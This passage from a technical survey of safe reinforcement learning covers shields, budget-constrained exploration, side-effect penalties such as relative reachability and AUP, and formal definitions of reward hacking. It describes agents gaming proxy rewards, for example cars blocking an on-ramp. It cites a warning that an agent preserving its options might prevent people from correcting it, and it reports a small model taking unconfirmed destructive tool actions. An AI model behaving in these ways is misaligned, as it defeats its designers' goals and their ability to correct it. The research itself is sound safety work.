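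In a driving simulation, the shielded agent never hit a wall and learned faster, while the unshielded one was still crashing at the end of training. In Seaquest, a submarine video game, a shield that enforced rules about oxygen and surfacing left the score about the same. The shield had an exact model of the environment in the grid tests, so the experiments show what a shield does when its model is right.

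Hashimoto and colleagues try to learn the shield from data. They assume the transition probabilities are linear in features the designer knows, and they need a safe set to start from. Their method looks for a set of states from which the agent can stay inside the set for N steps with probability at least 1 − ε. With N = 10 and ε = 0.05, that guarantees a probability of only 0.95¹⁰, or about 0.60, of staying inside for 100 steps. The proof applies to a set chosen independently of the data. They present the full procedure, which reuses its data to search for the set and update the shield, as a practical template without a complete guarantee.

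### Keeping every policy within its budget

A limit on expected cost is easier to keep during learning than a limit on every step, provided that the designer knows one policy that meets it with room to spare. Ni and Kamgarpour (2023), in *A safe exploration approach to constrained Markov decision processes*, start from such a policy and use small steps to increase

J(π) + η · log(d − J_c(π)).

The logarithm falls towards minus infinity as the cost J_c(π) approaches the budget d, which pushes the policy away from the limit. For the parcel robot, the function is 6 + 4p + η · log(0.1 − 0.2p), and its maximum is at p = ½ − η/4. With η = 0.4, the robot starts on the long route and gradually raises p to 0.4, where it breaks 0.08 vases per delivery and earns a return of 7.6. The return at the maximum is 8 − η, so a smaller η brings it closer to 8. With small enough steps, p never exceeds ½ while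 the robot learns.

The agent has to estimate its cost from experience, and near the limit a small error could put it over budget. For a given accuracy, the number of runs needed for each update grows with the inverse fourth power of the unused budget, so halving the unused budget requires 16 times as many runs. Ni and Kamgarpour prove that, with high probability, every policy during training stays within the budget and the final policy is close to the best. Apart from logarithmic factors, halving the allowed shortfall in the final policy's return requires 64 times as much data. The best comparable method requires 16 times as much, but it only prevents violations on average over training.

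The proof also assumes that the policy class is rich enough and that, near the limit, some change to the policy always reduces the cost. In a small gridworld, two older algorithms also stayed safe, but only after their step sizes were tuned by hand, whereas the new algorithm calculated its own.

In *Sampling-Based Safe Reinforcement Learning* (May 2026), Vignola, Lee and colleagues use a learned model of the dynamics to choose policies that are safe under every plausible version of the environment. Suppose the parcel robot's designer knows only that the chance of breakage on the short route is between 0.05 and 0.4. A policy is safe in the worst case if 0.4p ≤ 0.1, so p can be at most 0.25 at first. If deliveries narrow the range to between 0.15 and 0.25, p can rise to 0.4.

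For a real robot, nobody can check every plausible model. The algorithm, SBSRL, draws a finite number of models at random and requires the policy to stay within a slightly reduced budget in all of them. If there are enough models, at least one is probably close to the true one, and the reduction covers the remaining difference. SBSRL also requires each policy to pass through enough uncertain situations to learn from them, and learning stops when no safe policy does so.

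The guarantee requires a prior model with a known bound B on its error, and at least one policy that is safe under every model within that bound. Under these conditions, with high probability, the expected cost stays within the budget in every episode, and learning ends after finitely many episodes. But the number of models grows exponentially with the number of state variables. With B = 2, each extra variable multiplies the number of models by more than seven.

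In practice, far fewer models were enough. In two simulated tasks, swinging up a pendulum and balancing a pole on a cart, SBSRL stayed within its budget throughout training, while a version that checked only the average model exceeded the budget in both. Vignola and colleagues also tested SBSRL on a remote-controlled race car that had to drive around a stack of tyres, starting from a policy learned from recorded drives. Over three training runs, the car improved on that policy and kept its collision costs within the limit. The car used an ensemble of neural networks instead of Gaussian processes, so the proof does not apply to this test.

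SBSRL and Ni and Kamgarpour's algorithm both limit only the average cost, so a single episode may still end in a serious accident.

### When the prior knowledge is wrong

A starting policy may be less safe than it appears in testing. Suppose a policy breaks a vase in 11% of deliveries, slightly over the budget. About a third of the time, it will break at most one vase in 20 test deliveries, and the designer will see a rate of 5% or less and approve it. Rare accidents are even harder to rule out. To show with 95% confidence that a policy causes fewer than one accident in 1,000 runs, the designer needs about 3,000 runs without an accident before safe exploration can begin.

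The limit L on how fast safety changes can be set too high or too low. In the nine-cell row, if the designer sets L = 2, the value of 1.5 in cell 3 certifies no other cell, and the robot never moves. If L = 0.25, cell 3 appears to guarantee a safety of at least 1.5 − 5 × 0.25 = 0.25 in cell 8, the one unsafe cell, so the robot may drive straight into it. Measurements could reveal this error, because safety changes by 0.7 between cells 3 and 4, more than L allows. But on a flat plateau that ends in a cliff, every measurement before the edge would be consistent with the small L.

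Sometimes the prior knowledge is correct but the agent has no safe path to the goal. If the parcel has to go to cell 9, no choice of L and no finer grid will help, because the only path crosses cell 8. The proofs therefore guarantee the best result only within the part the agent can safely reach. Vignola and colleagues point out that policies can be separated in the same way. Two groups of policies may both be safe while every gradual change from one to the other passes through unsafe policies, and SBSRL finds a near-optimal policy only among those connected to its starting point. To reach the other group, the designer has to supply a safe starting point there or accept some risk in between.

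A shield's abstraction fails if the environment does something the abstraction leaves out. If water could flow into the tank at 3 litres per second, opening the valve at 93 litres could bring the level to 102 before the valve could close. The shield would permit this, since in its model the level cannot pass 99. In the construction by Alshiekh and colleagues, any observation that contradicts the abstraction counts as a win for the agent. From then on the shield permits every action and no longer protects the agent. A designer can add a rule that stops the system or calls a person at that point, but only if stopping is itself safe.

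## Penalising side effects

A rule against all irreversible changes would also forbid the delivery, so the robot needs a rule that discourages breaking the vase but still allows the changes the task requires. Most attempts at such a rule subtract a penalty for side effects from the reward.

### Why a list of harms stays incomplete

A designer cannot penalise every harm by name, because nobody can list everything an agent should leave alone. A list for one house might include vases, lamps, carpets and the cat, but the next house would need other entries. Turner, Ratzlaff and Tadepalli (2020), in *Avoiding Side Effects in Complex Environments*, call this a version of the frame problem, an old difficulty in artificial intelligence that arises because an action leaves almost everything in the world unchanged.

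Lindner, Matoba and Meulemans (2021), in *Challenges for Using Impact Regularizers to Avoid Negative Side Effects*, divide the true reward into a part for the task and a part for the environment. Designers usually get the task part roughly right, since the task is their reason for building the agent, but the environment part has to cover everything else that might happen. People have already arranged most environments to suit themselves, so a penalty on large changes can serve as a coarse approximation of the environment part.

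Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues (2018), in *Penalizing side effects using stepwise relative reachability*, compare breaking a vase on the way across a room with breaking eggs for an omelette. Both changes are irreversible, but the robot can walk around the vase and cannot make an omelette without breaking eggs. With a penalty, unlike a constraint, a large enough reward can outweigh the change. The agent therefore maximises

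R(sₜ, aₜ) − λ · d(sₜ₊₁, s′ₜ₊₁).

Here s′ₜ₊₁ is the impact baseline, the state against which the designer measures side effects. The function d measures how far the actual state deviates from this baseline, and the weight λ sets the penalty per unit of deviation. The designer has to choose all three, and each choice can give the agent a bad incentive.

### Three baselines and their incentives

The simplest baseline is the starting state. It works if the agent is the only source of change. If the environment also changes on its own, this baseline gives the agent a reason to interfere by preventing events unrelated to its task. Krakovna and colleagues illustrate this with a sushi restaurant, where a dish moves along a conveyor belt towards a customer who will eat it. Eating the sushi is irreversible, so an agent can reduce its penalty by taking the dish off the belt.

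A second baseline is the state the environment would be in if the agent had done nothing since the start. The customer eats the sushi then too, so the agent no longer gains by interfering. However, it may now gain by undoing its own work, which is called offsetting. Suppose a vase is about to fall off the end of a belt, and the agent receives a reward for removing it. The vase would break if the agent did nothing, so an intact vase is a deviation from the baseline. The agent receives the reward once but incurs the penalty at every later step. It can therefore do best by collecting the reward and then putting the vase back on the belt.

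The third baseline, stepwise inaction, is the state that would have resulted if the agent had skipped only its last action. The agent receives a penalty for each change only once, when it makes the change, and gains nothing by reversing it later.

Stepwise inaction alone misses delayed harm. If the agent puts a vase on the belt, the vase is still intact one step later, and by the time it breaks, the baseline already includes the breakage. The usual solution is an inaction rollout, in which a model of the environment predicts what would follow if the agent did nothing more, once from the actual state and once from the baseline state. The penalty then compares the two predicted futures.

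Even with rollouts, the agent may have no reason to prevent harm that its earlier actions will cause. *Avoiding Side Effects By Considering Future Tasks* (Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues, 2020) gives the example of an agent that opens the front door to go shopping. If the door stays open, the wind will knock over a vase. The agent is penalised for the broken vase when it opens the door, because the rollout assumes that it does nothing afterwards. Closing the door does not cancel that penalty, so the agent leaves it open. If the baseline is instead inaction from the start, the vase is intact in the baseline, and closing the door removes the penalty.

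| Baseline | Bad incentive | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Starting state | Interference | Taking the customer's sushi off the belt |
| Inaction from the start | Offsetting the task's own benefit | Putting the rescued vase back on the belt |
| Inaction for one step | Leaving its own delayed harm in place | Not closing the door |

Because of the door example, the 2020 paper recommends inaction from the start, whereas the 2018 paper had recommended stepwise inaction.

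### Measuring the deviation

One measure is whether the agent can still reach the baseline state. Let ρ(s, x) be the reachability of state x from state s, defined as the expected value of γᴺ under the best policy, where N is the number of steps the agent needs. Without discounting, this is the highest probability of ever reaching x. The unreachability penalty is 1 − ρ(s, s′), where s is the current state and s′ is the baseline state. The penalty is at its maximum of 1 after any irreversible action, so an agent that has broken one vase receives no further penalty for breaking ninety-nine more.

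Relative reachability instead averages the loss of reachability over all states:

d(s, s′) = (1/|S|) · Σ max(ρ(s′, x) − ρ(s, x), 0), summed over all states x.

Suppose a room contains a hundred vases and the robot could break any of them. Each broken vase halves the number of states the robot can still reach, so without discounting the penalty is ½ for one vase, ¾ for two and almost 1 for all hundred. The penalty for breaking all hundred is less than twice the penalty for breaking one. Krakovna and colleagues suggest giving states different weights, which could correct this, but someone would have to supply the weights.

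Attainable utility preservation (AUP) replaces states with a set of auxiliary reward functions, which may be random and need not include the true reward. The idea is that an action which leaves the agent equally able to pursue many different goals probably also preserves what the designer wants. Let Qᵢ(s, a) be the best return the agent could get on auxiliary reward i after taking action a in state s, and let a₀ be the action of doing nothing. In the form that Overman and Bayati (2026), in *Calibrating Conservatism for Scalable Oversight*, restate, the scaled penalty is

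Σ |Qᵢ(s, a) − Qᵢ(s, a₀)| / Σ Qᵢ(s, a₀), with both sums over the auxiliary rewards.

Dividing by the second sum makes the units of the auxiliary rewards irrelevant.

The future-task method from 2020 rewards the agent for what it could still do next. It imagines that after the current task the agent will receive another, such as putting flowers in the vase. Each possible task i has a probability F(i) and a goal state, and Nᵢ(s) is the number of steps the agent needs to get there from s. The method adds

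λ · D(s) · Σ F(i) · E[γ^max(Nᵢ(s), Nᵢ(s′))]

to the reward, where D(s) is 1 at the end of the task and 1 − γ before it. Side effects reduce this bonus, so it works like a penalty.

The maximum in the exponent prevents interference. If the customer eats the sushi by default, a future task that needs the sushi is unreachable from the baseline state s′. Its term is then zero whatever the agent does, so saving the sushi earns nothing. Krakovna and colleagues define an interference incentive as existing when, with the task reward removed, some policy earns more of the added reward than the baseline policy does. They prove that no such incentive exists in a deterministic environment. In that setting, the added reward also creates the same incentives as relative reachability, because γ^max(n, n′) is the smaller of γⁿ and γⁿ′.

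The proof does not cover chance events. If a visitor knocks over a vase on 10% of days, the agent should leave the visitor alone on those days and avoid breaking the vase on the others. The baseline would have to match what was going to happen on that particular day, which requires a simulator.

### A shortcut and a detour

Suppose a robot has two auxiliary rewards. If it does nothing, it can attain 10 on the first and 4 on the second. A shortcut would damage something that the second one needs, which leaves 10 and 1. The scaled AUP penalty for the shortcut is

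(|10 − 10| + |1 − 4|) / (10 + 4) = 3/14, or about 0.21.

If the shortcut earns a reward of 1 and a harmless detour earns 0.9, the shortcut is worth 1 − 3λ/14 after the penalty. The robot takes the detour when 3λ/14 exceeds 0.1, or when λ is above about 0.47.

AUP also penalises gains. A shortcut that raised the second value from 4 to 7 would incur the same penalty of 3/14, even though it would leave the robot with more options. Relative reachability would not penalise it. Penalising gains discourages an agent from acquiring power it does not need, but it also discourages improvements.

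The right value of λ depends on how the designer defines the penalty, so a value that works in one paper is a poor guide to the right value in another. The later AUP experiments divide the total change by the number of auxiliary rewards instead of scaling it. The shortcut's penalty is then 3/2, and the robot switches to the detour at λ = 0.067.

### Gridworld tests from 2018 to 2020

The first comparisons used grids small enough for the agent to store a separate value for each state. In the 2018 study, Krakovna and colleagues combined each of the three baselines with unreachability, relative reachability and attainable utility, and averaged the results over 20 random seeds.

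On the sushi belt, relative reachability and attainable utility caused interference when used with the starting-state baseline and almost none when used with the other two baselines. Unreachability passed with the starting-state baseline because the belt makes the starting state unreachable whatever the agent does, so the penalty is constant and has no effect.

On the vase belt, most penalties that used inaction from the start as the baseline made the agent put the vase back. The undiscounted penalties that counted only losses did not, because taking the vase off is reversible and so incurs no penalty. Every penalty passed with the stepwise inaction baseline. In the box-pushing gridworld, unreachability failed with every baseline because even the safe push is technically irreversible. The other two measures passed with every baseline.

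These results show what each penalty can achieve with the best weight. For every penalty and environment, the researchers tried eight weights from 0.1 to 300 and kept the one with the highest hidden performance score. A designer without this score could not choose the weight this way.

The 2020 study used a fairer rule, picking the largest weight that still let the agent complete its task. It compared the future-task method with a simple reward for being able to return to the start. The test environments included two puzzles in which the agent collects coins and can push boxes where it cannot retrieve them. The table gives the average number of interferences or side effects per episode.

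| Added reward | Sushi | Vase in the way | Box | Two boxes, two coins | Three boxes, three coins |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 1 | 1 | 2 | 3 |
| Return to the start | 0 | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 |
| Future tasks, no baseline | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | Out of memory |
| Future tasks with baseline | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | Out of memory |
| The same, neural network | 0.05 | 0.12 | 0.22 | 0.53 | 1.04 |

Collecting a coin is irreversible, so the agent with the return reward lost that reward at the first coin and then had no incentive to avoid side effects with the boxes. The future-task agent with a baseline made no mistakes, but the exact calculation ran out of memory with three boxes. A neural network could handle three boxes, but about a third of the side effects remained.

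### SafeLife

In 2020, Turner and colleagues applied AUP to SafeLife, a much larger environment based on Conway's Game of Life. The cells of a grid live or die at each step depending on their neighbours, and the agent moves through the grid and can create or destroy cells. It is rewarded for either building grey patterns in marked places or removing red cells, and the reward does not depend on the fragile green patterns nearby. The side-effect score measures how much the final arrangement of green cells differs from what it would have been without the agent. Disturbing one green pattern adds about 4 to this score.

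The agent first explored at random for 100,000 steps, and a neural network learned to compress each image of the grid into a single number. This number served as the only auxiliary reward, because random rewards over billions of states would have been too hard to learn. The agent spent the next million steps learning how much of this reward it could obtain after each action. It then trained on the task with the penalty for 3.9 million steps, while the penalty weight λ rose gradually from 0.001 to 0.1.

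For comparison, another agent trained with the same algorithm, proximal policy optimization (PPO), without a penalty.

| Task | AUP's reward compared with PPO | AUP's side effects compared with PPO |
|---|---|---|
| Build patterns, few green cells | Higher | 28% |
| Build patterns, more green cells | Lower | 63% |
| Build patterns, new cells appear at random | 111% | 39% |
| Remove red cells | About equal | About 75% |

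With a simpler penalty on every difference from the starting state, the agent caused fewer side effects than with AUP on two of the static tasks, but it always earned less reward. When new cells appeared at random, it wandered about and usually earned nothing, which shows the weakness of a starting-state baseline in a changing environment.

AUP does better because it penalises changes only slightly if the agent can easily reverse them. If two states are k steps apart in both directions and rewards lie between 0 and 1, their attainable values differ by at most (1 − γᵏ)/(1 − γ). With the γ of 0.97 used here, a move the agent can undo in one step changes any attainable value by at most 1, where the maximum is about 33. Moving a crate out of the way therefore incurs only a small penalty.

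One auxiliary reward was enough, and using four or eight gave worse results. Turner and colleagues had expected more auxiliary rewards to help, as they had in small grids. They suspect that destroying patterns lowers the attainable value of most rewards at once, so a single reward is representative, but they did not test this. The agent became more cautious with the penalty weight λ at 0.5, and it stopped moving at higher values.

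The main tests used the same eight levels for training and evaluation. In further tests with a new level in every episode, side effects increased but stayed below PPO's. SafeLife's side-effect score uses an inaction baseline, so it cannot show whether inaction is the right comparison.

### The designer's hidden reward

The penalties described so far rest on intuition about what counts as a disturbance. Turner, Saxena and Tadepalli (2022), in *Formalizing the Problem of Side Effect Regularization*, derive a similar trade-off from a different problem. The designer knows the true reward and reveals it to the agent at some later step. Until then, the agent has only a probability distribution over possible rewards, and it should act so that it can do well whichever one is revealed.

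This is a partially observable problem, and such problems are very hard to solve in general. But if the designer reveals the reward with a fixed probability p at each step, it reduces to an ordinary MDP. Until the agent learns the true reward, its best policy is the optimal one for

R′(s) = (1 − p) · (average reward in s) + p · (average attainable value from s),

with the discount factor (1 − p)γ. Both averages are over the possible rewards.

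The robot with the shortcut can illustrate this if its two auxiliary rewards are treated as equally likely candidates for the true reward, and its task rewards of 1 and 0.9 as the averages. The average attainable value is 7 after the detour and 5.5 after the shortcut. In a single step, the detour is better if 1.5p > 0.1(1 − p), which means p > 1/16. Turner and colleagues also rewrite the solution as a penalty relative to inaction, with weight p/(1 − p). At p = 1/16 that weight is 1/15, or about 0.067, the λ at which the robot switched under the unscaled penalty.

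In this model, λ is the odds that the designer will correct the agent at the next step. If the designer will never correct the agent, preserving its options has no value, and it should maximise the average reward.

Turner and colleagues tested attainable utility preservation (AUP) in two small grids by switching the agent to a new reward after ten steps. They drew 1,000 random rewards for each grid. In the grid with a box, AUP scored higher than an agent without a penalty on 78% of the rewards. In the grid with a pacing person, it did so on only 49%, although its average score was slightly higher. They could not explain the difference. They also did not derive AUP from their model, and they describe choosing a baseline and a way to count changes as still "more of an art than a science".

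The model assumes the agent cannot affect whether the correction arrives. Turner and colleagues warn that in a shared environment, an agent that preserves its own ability to pursue goals might prevent people from correcting it.

### Objections and replies

Lindner and colleagues argue that inaction is often unsafe. For example, a car crashes if its driver does nothing on a motorway. With a stepwise baseline, the crash is the default at every moment, so any lesser damage may go unpenalised. Krakovna and colleagues noticed the same problem in 2018 and suggested a better default policy, such as following the road. That works when an expert can write such a policy, but each new task requires a new one.

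Offsetting is harder to fix because it is sometimes right. The agent should close the door behind it but should not put the vase back on the belt. Krakovna and colleagues propose to allow all offsetting and let the task reward prevent the bad kind, by rewarding the agent for every step in which the vase is safe. Lindner and colleagues reply that a reward large enough for this could also outweigh the penalty for real side effects. It would also give the agent a reason to avoid being switched off, and some tasks have no finished state to reward. They would rather use a causal graph of the environment to protect the consequences of reaching the goal and allow the agent to undo everything else. Their approach requires such a graph, and they leave tasks without a clear goal as an open problem.

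A third objection is that the penalties measure how much changes, regardless of whether the change is bad. Lindner and colleagues imagine a chemical plant that is penalised for each kilogram of waste. The penalty favours a reaction that releases a little poison over one that releases more oxygen, and no value of λ corrects this. Auxiliary rewards that reflect what people care about could correct it, but then the designer is back to listing harms.

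Chaotic environments pose another problem. If every movement eventually changes the weather, every action leads to a very different state from inaction, and a penalty on differences between states would stop the agent from moving. AUP's results in SafeLife are a partial answer, since it reduced side effects there even though the underlying Game of Life is chaotic. AUP compares what the agent can attain, which usually changes less than the state does. Lindner and colleagues suggest comparing probabilities of outcomes instead of single futures, so that changes that would have happened by chance anyway cancel out.

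The last objection concerns λ, the weight on the side-effect penalty. A designer might start with a high value, at which the agent does nothing, and lower it until the agent does its task. The first value at which the agent acts may already be unsafe.

For the parcel robot, there may be no good value of λ. Suppose the robot can still move about after the delivery, and a stepwise penalty uses undiscounted relative reachability. The delivery halves the number of states the robot can reach, and breaking the vase halves it again. The expected penalty is then 0.5 for the long route and 0.8 × 0.5 + 0.2 × 0.75 = 0.55 for the short one, so the long route is worth 6 − 0.5λ and the short route 10 − 0.55λ. The long route is better than the short one only when λ is above 80, but when λ is above about 18, the robot does best by not delivering at all. If the designer exempts the parcel from the penalty,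 the expected penalty is 0 for the long route and 0.1 for the short one, and any λ above 40 produces the long route. In this example, the designer has to specify which changes belong to the task.

In a review on the Alignment Forum, a discussion site for AI safety research, Schimpf and Fluri assess relative reachability, AUP and future tasks against three requirements. A method should come with guarantees before its first real-world use, work when the agent cannot observe everything, and allow drastic actions that are good. They argue, without experiments, that none of the three methods meets all the requirements.

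The demand for guarantees is fair, because the agent must learn reachabilities or auxiliary values by exploring, and the penalty gives no protection until then. Turner and colleagues acknowledge that AUP can make harmful mistakes during training. But no learning method is safe from the first step without prior knowledge, so this is a reason to combine a penalty with safe exploration. Schimpf and Fluri concede on observability that AUP may need only a value function that the agent can learn. Even so, no penalty can cover effects that the agent's model leaves out.

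The future-task method can fail when an agent prevents a second, destructive AI system from appearing. The method gives the agent a bonus for keeping future tasks possible, but counts only tasks that would also be possible in a simulated baseline where the agent does nothing. In that baseline, the destructive system appears and makes nearly every future task impossible. The bonus is therefore close to zero whatever the real agent does, and the method no longer discourages side effects.

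A household robot that puts out a fire could then break every vase without losing any bonus, because in its baseline the house has burnt down. Stepwise inaction avoids this by starting each comparison from the current state of the house. But AUP with stepwise inaction would penalise putting out the fire, since that changes what the robot can attain.

Two suggestions in the comments under the review are to start with a strict penalty and relax it as the agent learns, and to have people approve drastic actions. Lindner and colleagues similarly propose asking the designer when the penalty is high. This would allow good drastic actions, provided the people asked can foresee the consequences.

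### Adjusting λ to a target rate of harm

In May 2026, Overman and Bayati proposed a way to set λ during use. They keep the form of the AUP penalty but replace the auxiliary values with scores from any set of overseers, such as smaller language models:

Δ(s, a) = Σ |qᵢ(s, a) − qᵢ(s, a₀)|.

Here qᵢ(s, a) is the score that overseer i gives to action a, and a₀ is a safe default action. The agent chooses the action with the highest U(s, a) − λΔ(s, a), where U is its own estimate of how useful the action is. After each step it observes a loss ℓ between 0 and 1, which measures the harm done, and updates

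λ ← λ + η(ℓ − α),

where α is the rate of harm the designer will accept and η is a step size. With α = 0.1 and η = 0.1, a full violation raises λ by 0.09 and a harmless step lowers it by 0.01, so λ stays level on average when one step in ten is a violation. The rule resembles the multiplier update for constrained MDPs, except that λ is the price of deviating from the default and not the price of harm itself.

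Overman and Bayati prove that after t + 1 steps the average loss is at most

α + ((λ̄ − λ₀)/η + 1)/(t + 1),

where λ₀ is the initial weight and λ̄ is a weight at which the agent always chooses the default action. The guarantee holds for any sequence of situations, even one that an adversary picks. It requires that the default action is harmless and that the overseers' scores distinguish it from every other action.

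One test of the method used MACHIAVELLI, a benchmark of text adventure games with labels for unethical actions. Claude Sonnet 4.5 played the game *Hero of Kendrickstone*, and five copies of the smaller Claude Haiku 4.5 scored its options for harm, honesty, autonomy, fairness and trust. The default was the option with the fewest violations, and only avoidable violations counted as losses. The results are averages over ten runs of 100 steps.

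| Setting | Violations | Reward |
|---|---|---|
| Always the default action | 0% | 35.0 |
| Target of 5% | 6.2% | 39.5 |
| Target of 10% | 10.9% | 49.0 |
| Target of 15% | 12.7% | 55.5 |
| No penalty | 21.5% | 54.0 |

With a target of 15%, the agent committed about 40% fewer violations than it did without a penalty, with no visible loss of reward. The 5% target was too strict for such short runs. If λ̄ were 1, the bound for 100 steps with η = 0.1 would be 16%, which is 11 percentage points above that target.

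This removes the guesswork from setting λ, but the agent has to find out after each step how much harm it did. In the game, separate calls to Sonnet 4.5 counted the violations. The original difficulty was that nobody can list all the harms in advance, and this method still needs someone or something to recognise them afterwards. Overman and Bayati also note that controlling a long-run rate is poorly suited to very rare catastrophes.

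### Language models that use tools

Side effects have become a practical problem for language models that send emails, edit calendars and buy things. These models act through a limited set of software tools, so listing their possible effects is more feasible than it would be for an agent acting in a house. In *Small Agents Should Know What Their Tools Do*, Kovalenko and Redchych (2026) built a simulated office in which each of 18 tools comes with a declaration of what it can read and change, and whether its effect is reversible. They class sending an email as destructive because the recipients will have read it, although the mailbox only gains a message. A reachability measure based only on the state of the mailbox could miss this.

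A program replays the model's actions and checks the result against the declarations. The model fails a task if anything outside the goal has changed, or if it took a destructive action without the user's confirmation. Qwen3-4B, a small open model, took 94 unconfirmed destructive actions in 498 tasks and changed unrelated items in 10% of them. After training on examples of correct behaviour, it completed 99.4% of the tasks with no violations.

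Kovalenko and Redchych also trained models to avoid specific bad actions, including unconfirmed deletions and repeated messages. This added nothing to what further training on good examples achieved.

The good behaviour carried over only partly to new tools. In an online shop that was not part of the model's training, success rose from 74% to 83%, but the model lost much of its tendency to request confirmation before irreversible actions. Kovalenko and Redchych found that this tendency depended on the names of the office tools. Adding each tool's effects to its description helped only a little.

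## Testing whether a reward can be hacked

Subtracting a side-effect penalty from the reward produces a new proxy reward, which may still differ from the true reward. Before training an agent on it, the designer wants to know whether the agent could hack it, that is, gain proxy reward in a way that lowers the true reward.

Skalse and colleagues gave the first formal definition of this property in 2022. They take two reward functions, R₁ and R₂, in the same environment, together with a set of policies that the agent might follow. The rewards are hackable if the set contains policies π and π′ with

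J₁(π) < J₁(π′) and J₂(π) > J₂(π′).

Two reward functions R₁ and R₂ are hackable on a set of policies if switching from some policy π in the set to another policy π′ in the set raises the return under R₁ and lowers it under R₂. Otherwise, they are unhackable. A switch that raises one return and leaves the other unchanged does not make the rewards hackable.

Some pairs are unhackable for uninteresting reasons, either because the two rewards are equivalent, meaning they rank all policies in the same order, or because one of them is trivial, meaning every policy has the same return under it. For the parcel robot, taking the short route more often always raises the proxy return. If the penalty for a broken vase is 30 points, taking that route more often lowers the true return, so the rewards are hackable. If the penalty is only 10 points, the true return rises too, and the rewards are equivalent.

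A proxy reward counts as hackable if even one switch between policies in the set raises it but lowers the true reward. Skalse and colleagues chose this cautious rule because nobody can predict which policies a deep learning algorithm will pass through, or where it will stop.

### Three rooms to clean

Their main example is a household robot that can clean an attic, a bedroom and a kitchen. Each room has a value, and the return is the total value of the rooms the robot cleans.

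| True values (attic, bedroom, kitchen) | Proxy values | Hackable? | Reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1, 1, 1 | 1, 1, 0 | No | A plan with a higher proxy return never cleans fewer rooms |
| 1, 1, 1 | 1, 0, 0 | Yes | The proxy ranks the attic above the bedroom and kitchen together |
| 1, 1.5, 2 | 1, 1, 1 | No | Any two rooms are worth more than any one room |
| 1, 1.5, 3 | 1, 1, 1 | Yes | The kitchen alone is worth 3, the attic and bedroom only 2.5 |

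In the first two rows, the designer leaves rooms out of the instructions. Omitting only the kitchen does no harm because it is worth no more than either of the other rooms, but omitting the bedroom as well does, because the two missing rooms are together worth twice as much as the attic. In the last two rows, the designer uses the same proxy, which treats all rooms alike. Whether that is safe depends on the exact value of the kitchen, so the designer cannot judge whether the proxy is safe without knowing something about the true reward.

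### Why so few pairs pass

So far the robot either always cleans a room or never does. If it can also clean each room with some probability, the two rewards in the first row of the table, which were unhackable, become hackable. A robot that cleans every room half the time has a proxy return of 1 and a true return of 1.5. If it instead cleans the attic and bedroom 60% of the time and the kitchen 10% of the time, its proxy return rises to 1.2 but its true return falls to 1.3.

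This happens in every MDP, and the reason is that the return is linear in the occupancy measure. Each non-trivial reward has one direction in the solid of valid occupancies along which its return rises fastest. Let u₁ and u₂ be arrows of length 1 in those directions for the two rewards, with an angle θ between them. A small step v changes the first return in proportion to u₁ · v and the second in proportion to u₂ · v. For the step v = u₁ − u₂,

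u₁ · v = 1 − cos θ and u₂ · v = cos θ − 1.

Unless θ is zero, the first number is positive and the second is negative, so the step raises one return and lowers the other. If θ is zero, the returns rise and fall together and the rewards are equivalent.

The agent must also be able to take the step, and it can if it starts from a policy that gives every action a positive probability. The occupancy measure of such a policy is in the interior of the solid, so a short enough step in any direction leads to the occupancy measure of another policy. Over the set of all stochastic policies, two rewards can therefore be unhackable only if they are equivalent or at least one of them is trivial.

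The same argument still applies if we consider only policies that come close to the best proxy return, or only policies that are nearly deterministic. Skalse and colleagues show that both sets contain a small region in which the policy can be varied in every direction.

With a finite set of policies, the points are separate, so such a step may not land on any policy in the set. Skalse and colleagues prove that every reward in this case forms an unhackable pair with some reward that is neither trivial nor equivalent to it, provided that at least two of the policies have different occupancies. To find the second reward, they gradually rotate the direction of the first and stop when further rotation would reverse the ranking of some pair of policies. At that point the rotated reward ranks the two policies equally, and a tie does not make the rewards hackable.

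A finite MDP has finitely many deterministic policies, which is why the cleaning robot had unhackable proxies at first. But such a proxy can ignore few differences between policies. An example with two states and two actions has four deterministic policies and 24 ways to rank them without ties, 12 of which some reward function can produce. For each of those 12 rankings, a simpler reward can tie two of the policies, but tying three always makes all four equal. The result for finite policy sets also has limited use for neural networks, since most training methods change action probabilities gradually, moving through a continuous range of policies.

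### Whether the test is too strict

Almost every realistic proxy fails this test, and Skalse and colleagues themselves call their definition "arguably too strict". It treats the true and proxy rewards symmetrically, although the dangers are not symmetric. A dishwashing robot could in principle do enormous good by solving climate change, which earns it no proxy reward. That makes its reward hackable, but the robot is very unlikely to find such a policy while learning to wash dishes. The definition also ignores how large the loss is. Because nearly every proxy fails the test, it cannot distinguish proxies that lead to hacking in training from those that don't. In an earlier study that Skalse and colleagues cite, Pan and colleagues built proxies by hand for several environments, and training on them led to reward hacking in 5 of 9 cases.

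In many known cases, the true return rises before it falls. This is a form of Goodhart's law, the observation that a measure becomes less reliable once people aim for it. Linearity shows how this can arise in an MDP. Suppose a robot can clean at most one room a day. Cleaning the bedroom is worth 2 under the proxy and 1 under the true reward, while cleaning the kitchen is worth 1 under the proxy and 2 under the true reward. The robot starts idle and increases its proxy return by the steepest route, so its probability of cleaning the bedroom grows twice as fast as that of cleaning the kitchen.

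At first both returns rise. When the probabilities reach ⅔ and ⅓, the robot has no idle days left, its proxy return is 1.67 and its true return is 1.33. From then on it can gain proxy reward only by replacing kitchen days with bedroom days. The proxy return rises to 2 while the true return drops to 1. The robot's occupancies have reached a face of the solid and have to move along it, which lowers the true return even though the original direction raised it.

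Whether the final policy counts as a failure depends on which policy it is compared with. It is better than staying idle, which earns nothing, but worse than choosing between the rooms by coin toss, which has a true return of 1.5.

### Proxies that correlate with the true reward

Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan (2024), in *Correlated Proxies*, make that comparison part of the definition. They choose a base policy, a known and acceptable way of behaving. A reward counts as a proxy only if it has a positive correlation r with the true reward over the states and actions that the base policy visits. Reward hacking occurs when a policy optimised for such a proxy has a lower true return than the base policy.

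The first condition reflects how designers choose proxies. They picture typical behaviour and pick a signal that tracks success under it. In a traffic simulation, a few self-driving cars share a motorway with human drivers, and the true reward is the negative of everyone's total commuting time. Average speed is a reasonable proxy because higher speeds go with shorter commutes when people drive normally. But cars trained to maximise average speed learn to block the on-ramp, so motorway traffic flows freely while the cars on the ramp wait indefinitely. Human drivers almost never block the ramp, so designers could not have predicted this from the correlation under normal driving.

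The condition also excludes rewards that were never sensible, such as the negative of the true reward. Training on that would produce terrible behaviour, but few people would call it reward hacking.

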